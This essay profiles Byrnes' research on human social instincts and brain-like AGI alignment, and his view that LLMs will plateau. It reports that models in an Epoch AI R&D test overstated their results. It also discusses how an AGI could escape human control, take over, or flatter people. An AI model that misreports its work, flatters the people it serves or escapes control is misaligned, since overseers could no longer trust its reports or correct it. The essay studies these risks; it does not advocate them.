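Byrnes doubted that compassion depends on similarity. Dogs can be kind to goats, and he guessed that people like elephants because of their faces and the way they move. He thinks the brainstem uses crude cues to detect when something is probably a person. Its face detector seems to respond mainly to three dark blobs arranged in an upside-down triangle. A programmer could replace such cues with an ordinary image classifier that responds to anything they chose, even cockroaches. False alarms would be a serious problem, since an AGI that felt compassion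 for microbes or teddy bears could do a lot of damage. He was more worried that adult social emotions might need years of live conversation to develop, or might come as a package that nobody could edit. His answer addresses what triggers compassion, but not why people who find calves adorable so often eat veal.

### From empathetic simulations to a sketch

For years Byrnes had a vague idea of the answer, which he called "transient empathetic simulations". When someone thinks about another person's feelings, their own brain briefly and faintly produces something like those feelings. A fixed circuit can't read the thought, but it can detect and respond to the faint reaction. The idea extends his 2020 suggestion about imagined pain and the cringe.

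Byrnes was stuck because he was confused about how the details could work in the brain and had no worked example of an innate reaction to a specific kind of simulation, in a specific kind of situation, that matched everyday life and made evolutionary sense. In late 2023 he found a candidate, an innate drive to feel liked or admired. But he couldn't pin it down until he understood social status, so he spent part of early 2024 working that out in three posts, one of which replaced an earlier attempt he had come to think was flawed.

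Byrnes spent the rest of the year on the brain mechanism. One puzzle is how a simple circuit could distinguish a person's own feelings from those they imagine in someone else. In a post that April, he asked whether spatial attention might reveal the difference. He followed many other leads, which were mostly dead ends. One grew into a separate eight-part series on how people picture their own minds, with posts on trance, hallucinations, multiple personality and free will. The series appeared between September and early November. A grant committee would probably not have approved it as part of an AI safety plan.

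Byrnes published *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* on 22 November 2024. It proposes how the drive to be liked, compassion and spite could work in the brain. To his surprise, he concluded that compassion and spite depend on related mechanisms. The same faint feeling of another person's pain could be unpleasant if that person is a friend and pleasant if they are an enemy, so one circuit with a switch would produce both. He called 2024 a "banner year" and said that many details remained hazy.

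The sketch rests on other people's published neuroscience, everyday experience and arguments about what evolution would favor. Nobody has tested it directly. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells with peculiar functions, and researchers have not yet measured most of them. Byrnes says he could get stuck if he reaches a question that the existing literature doesn't answer. His main hope is connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, which with a lot of luck might start to produce many such measurements within a few years.

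Animal research offers a partial check on the idea that compassion and spite share most of their brain machinery. Byrnes found evidence that rodents feel compassion, but a brief search turned up no evidence of spite, by which he meant a rat going out of its way to make another rat miserable rather than just fighting back when attacked. If the idea is right, a species with compassion but not spite would need explaining. Rodents may lack the extra piece that produces spite, or nobody may have run the right experiment, and Byrnes leaves both possibilities open. A laboratory that works with rats could investigate this without a complete map of the brain.

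Byrnes values LessWrong for its comments, but he got little help there with the sketch after he published it. In early 2025, his list of posts on the site showed no comments on the sketch, compared with 50 on his post about conscious awareness and 32 on a short post about economics. He may have got what he needed from people who read the drafts. Still, very few readers can judge a theory of the hypothalamus, and a neuroscience journal is more likely to reach them. In December 2024, he put the neuroscience on hold to work out what it meant for AGI safety.

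### Advice to newcomers, and the money available

At the end of his 2022 series, Byrnes encourages readers to join him. He says the field is young enough that a newcomer can reach its frontier much faster than in particle physics, and that one way to get there is to read and write many posts and comments in their spare time. He doesn't think theoretical work like his requires a neuroscience doctorate, because doctoral students might learn many facts about the hypothalamus but almost certainly not how those facts relate to reward functions. He would leave the experiments to academic groups.

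Byrnes' firmest advice is that people who want to work on AGI safety should look for funders who want the same thing, and not settle for a compromise between what would help and what would impress a grant agency, a thesis committee or a boss. Early on, he looked for such a compromise himself, and although others had warned him that it was a bad idea, he underestimated how bad. He believes he did more good by blogging a little alongside a full-time job than he would have done by working all day on the best compromise he could find. This advice is easier to follow for someone who already has a well-paid job and can wait.

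In 2019 and 2020, strangers invited Byrnes to effective altruism events simply because he had started blogging about AGI safety, but he warns that far fewer people were doing so then. He is not looking to hire or supervise anyone, though he is happy to correspond and collaborate.

Byrnes updated his account of the funding in January 2026. He cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide, based on figures up to 2024 and including the safety teams at AI companies. The total depends heavily on what counts. Some people would include everything Anthropic spends, which he puts at $5 billion a year and rising, while others would say only a few scattered researchers are making real progress. He says most funders understand that paying more gets them better people, but nobody should expect to match AI industry salaries.

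These funding figures don't show how many people applied for grants to work independently, how many got one, or how many were still doing research a few years later, which is what someone about to leave a job would most want to know. Byrnes thinks people with good ideas in his area have a decent chance of finding funding, but his view may be skewed because he found it himself.

His area is also very small. Almost all the 150 million dollars funds work on LLMs and governance, and he guesses that technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1%, or less than 1.5 million dollars a year. McCaleb has promised George's project an average of more than 100 million dollars a year. If both figures are about right, Astera alone plans to spend over sixty times as much on building brain-inspired AGI as all funders were spending on technical alignment research outside LLMs.

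## Work on alignment itself and the bet against LLMs, 2025–2026

Byrnes left neuroscience because he expected to learn less and less from it, and spent 2025 applying his sketch of human social instincts to the technical alignment problem. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, he compared the work to wading through waist-deep mud. By December he still found the work difficult, but the difficulties were noticeably different.

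Neuroscience had been easier for Byrnes than alignment. Experimenters have already collected a great deal of evidence about the brain, and any question about how it works must have an answer. Nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI, because nobody has built one, and the alignment problem may have no solution. Byrnes also understood the topics surrounding his gaps in neuroscience, which was not the case in alignment. To keep his spirits up, he maintained a list of what he had learned since 2024.

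He also wanted to know why so many alignment researchers were more hopeful than he was. Some gave humanity at least a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence. In mid-2025 he explained his pessimism in two long posts, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*. He made notes for a third, about a world with several competing superintelligences, but dropped it because he had become more confident that a single one would end up in charge.

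### Two plans, neither of which he likes

Byrnes still had the two rough plans from his 2022 series. In the first, programmers directly shape what the AGI wants. His main objection to it is that the AGI never stops learning. Suppose an AGI wants to follow the law and then invents technologies that no law mentions. It has to decide what following the law now means, and nobody has tested how it will decide.

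In the other plan, programmers write a reward function inspired by human social instincts. Humans live among others who are about as fast and powerful as they are. Byrnes' biggest worry is that social instincts may have good effects only under those conditions, which would not hold for an AGI that could outthink and overpower everyone.

During 2025 he realised that the two plans differ only in how much the reward function keeps reshaping the AGI's desires. If it never stops, the AGI will eventually reach situations where the reward no longer matches what the programmers meant. If it stops, the AGI's understanding of the world keeps changing until the old desires no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes spent a long time rejecting each plan in turn, then noticed that human societies face the same dilemma and concluded that he would have to accept one risk or the other. He now leans towards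 letting the reshaping continue, as it does in people.

### Sympathy, approval and pride

By July 2026, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes was much more pessimistic about shaping desires directly and had set that plan aside. He had spent four months studying what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts.

He starts with two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward comes from the same mechanism when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want their friends to like them, admire them and give them credit for helping. Both drives reverse towards enemies. Sympathy turns into spite, as in his 2024 sketch, and the wish for approval turns into a wish to pick fights. Programmers could leave out this hostility by making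 the AGI regard everyone as a friend. Byrnes thinks they probably should, but he isn't certain that empathy would still work in a system that had never felt spite.

Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself, because an AGI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would restrain such an AGI, because in people it develops into pride. People imagine how others would see them, even absent or fictional ones, and some behave well because of how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. This can't be a simple desire for praise, since nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. An AGI that took pride in honesty and in respecting people's wishes would have a reason not to drug them.

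Byrnes tested this hope by examining his own motives. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could be sure of never getting caught, so perhaps nothing would stop it from lying. But he noticed that he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. He also hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. He concluded that he cares mainly about being honest and correct, and that an AGI's pride in those traits could survive an extreme imbalance of power if the AGI acquired it in the right way. His evidence is introspection, and he has never had the kind of power that would test his conclusion.

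He also worried that the desire for pleasure would win slowly. An AGI that respected social norms might still nudge them, year after year, until people accepted the heroin. Byrnes answers that an AGI with foresight could notice the drift and object to it. He adds that Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over. But the change from too weak to too strong could be abrupt, and a setting that works for a modest AGI might fail as it becomes more capable. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

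### The disagreeable nerd

An AGI would also need to take pride in the right things. Byrnes illustrates the problem with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might do this because people he admires are connoisseurs, or he might love wine first, come to admire others who talk about it well, and then feel proud of resembling them.

Byrnes distrusts admiration as a starting point for an AGI, because learning to seem honest is easier than learning to be honest. He would rather have programmers give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and enjoyment of understanding, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling people. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI".

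The nerd AGI's job would be to work out how to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence that others might build within months, and to explain the options to people, who would decide. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative seems worse to him. An AGI that acted on its own conclusions would almost certainly escape human control, and everybody's future would depend on its values. An AGI that wanted to be a helpful assistant would tell people what they wanted to hear. The nerd AGI might be right and still be ignored, especially if it recommended something drastic.

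Byrnes knows that he is describing himself, and says he probably likes the plan partly because it is familiar. He also concedes that plenty of disagreeable nerds disagree with one another about AGI. So his next project is to use research on human personality to work out how innate drives of different strengths produce different adults, such as those who are sincerely interested in the truth and those who mostly want to please. In January 2025, after reading a book about the heritability of human traits over the winter break, he spent a week on the subject. At the end of that year, he said the week had been surprisingly useful for alignment.

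The scenario assumes that attempts to stop or pause AGI have already failed. Byrnes expects the team that builds brain-like AGI to dismiss the risk of extinction or to think it easily solved. In public footnotes, he discusses his own employer, Astera, by name. He is glad that Astera has a few staff who work on safety, but says that his colleagues who are trying to build brain-like AGI don't all share his view of the danger. He also lists Astera with OpenAI among the groups that started building AGI because they hoped to do it more safely than others, and he thinks all these extra projects have only made the situation worse.

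### Why he expects LLMs to level off

This research is most valuable if LLMs don't become AGI first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the cortex's learning algorithm is more powerful than LLMs and that someone will eventually work it out. He expects it to need far less computing power than most people imagine, and to lead to superintelligence within about two years. Meanwhile, he expects LLMs to become more impressive tools, but not AGI in his sense.

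Byrnes published 19 posts on LessWrong between January and August 2026, and at least five were about LLMs. In July he argued that *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. AI companies first train their models to imitate mostly human-written text, then use reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model can learn something from every word it imitates, but a long attempt at a problem may teach it only whether the final answer was right. Byrnes estimates that even if RL took half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

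He offers a made-up calculation. Suppose a model with random weights has one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of solving a problem, imitation raises this to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Counting each doubling of the chance as one bit:

imitation: log₂(10<sup>−3</sup> / 10<sup>−100</sup>) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 10 bits

Byrnes himself says that the last ten bits make the difference between a useless model and a very useful one. When one commenter pointed out that goals and general reasoning skills may take up very little information and still matter more than everything else, he largely agreed. After another objection, he reworded a heading to compare how much information each method conveys, not how much it adds to what LLMs can do. The calculation therefore reasonably explains where LLMs get their knowledge, but it gives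 little evidence of how capable they can become.

An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can then take in new material only through its context window, the text it can see while it works. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes imagines training an LLM on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the LLM could not build on the material in them.

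His reason is that an LLM processes the context afresh for each word it produces, through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without first understanding matrices. If an unfamiliar subject needs more of these steps than the model has layers, the model can't understand a textbook on it. Writing notes for itself doesn't help, because it has to process the notes in the same way. A human student has no such limit, because studying changes her brain, and after a few weeks she can understand sentences that meant nothing to her before.

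Another commenter agreed that current LLMs would fail the test but thought future ones might pass it. The commenter suggested that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations so well suited to its own early layers that it would grasp the idea almost at once on the next reading. Byrnes doesn't believe that any such explanation exists, and nobody has run the experiment. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as new as linear algebra was in the 1800s.

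Even if he is right, developers could add a procedure that keeps updating an LLM's weights as it works. Byrnes leaves this possibility open, and says the post does not show that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. His published arguments about imitation and continual learning therefore don't fully explain his confidence that LLMs will level off. "Granted, LLMs haven't plateaued yet," he wrote in December 2025. "But any day now, right?" He calls this expectation a guess.

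He makes a more diplomatic argument to people who don't share his guess. Nobody knows yet what kind of algorithm will produce AGI, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds, and very few are preparing for the brain-like kind. This argument is much stronger, because even someone who gave brain-like AGI only a one-in-ten chance of arriving first could think it deserved more attention, if it is as neglected as he believes.

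Some of his work may also apply to LLMs. Byrnes thinks that LLMs get their kinder tendencies from imitating people, and that reinforcement learning dilutes these with a ruthless pursuit of reward. If companies rely more on it, they will need to know which rewards produce decent behavior.

### The evidence of 2026

LLMs kept improving in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and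 colleagues added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (unrelated to the Astera Institute) had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

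Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) supports Byrnes better. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

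Byrnes had responded to an earlier round of mathematical results in July. He compared them with a teenager who starts number theory and, after many years, understands the most advanced work in the field and writes notes her younger self couldn't have read. Mathematicians can usually follow an LLM's proof using concepts they already know or can find in human-written textbooks. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, with no human games to copy. In Byrnes' view, LLMs learn all of human mathematics by imitation and then add a little to it.

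The Yang–Mills proof fits this description fairly well, since it builds on decades of human work. ARC-AGI-3 is more awkward for him, because its designers tried to make past knowledge useless. He could reply that solving a short puzzle takes much less learning than creating a new field. He has already said something similar about programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. But each time LLMs succeed at something like this, he has to describe the ability he thinks they lack in a way that is a little harder to test.

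Byrnes believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs never will, but he finds it hard to say what LLMs will fail to do as a result. He is confident that they could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He is less sure that they couldn't wipe out humanity if they did not have to survive afterwards. These outcomes are so extreme that nobody could test his predictions in time to use them in choosing a research project.

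The results of October and November did not change Byrnes' mind. On 4 December 2026 he published a new edition of *My AGI safety research*, with almost the same threat model as the year before and the same claim that the brain's algorithm is more powerful than LLMs. He opened it with a joke adapted from the television comedy *The Good Place*, replacing mythical animals with projects that reliably reduce the risk from AI.

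### What others make of it

Others have written more favorably about his neuroscience than about his forecast. The Asterisk essay endorses the idea that studying how the brain steers its own learning will produce some of the most relevant insights for alignment, which could be true whether or not LLMs level off. Surveys of the field are a poor guide to work like his. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tries to include early-stage research, but its compilers admit they mostly capture work that someone could already write a paper about.

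In the post *My research agenda and work*, another alignment researcher expects developers to extend LLMs with systems that let the models learn continuously and manage their own work. The researcher thinks this is the most likely route to an AI capable of taking control of the future, and therefore tries to predict how those additions will affect alignment. But the post allows that Byrnes' "brain in a box in a basement" could still overtake LLMs because of limitations in how LLMs work.
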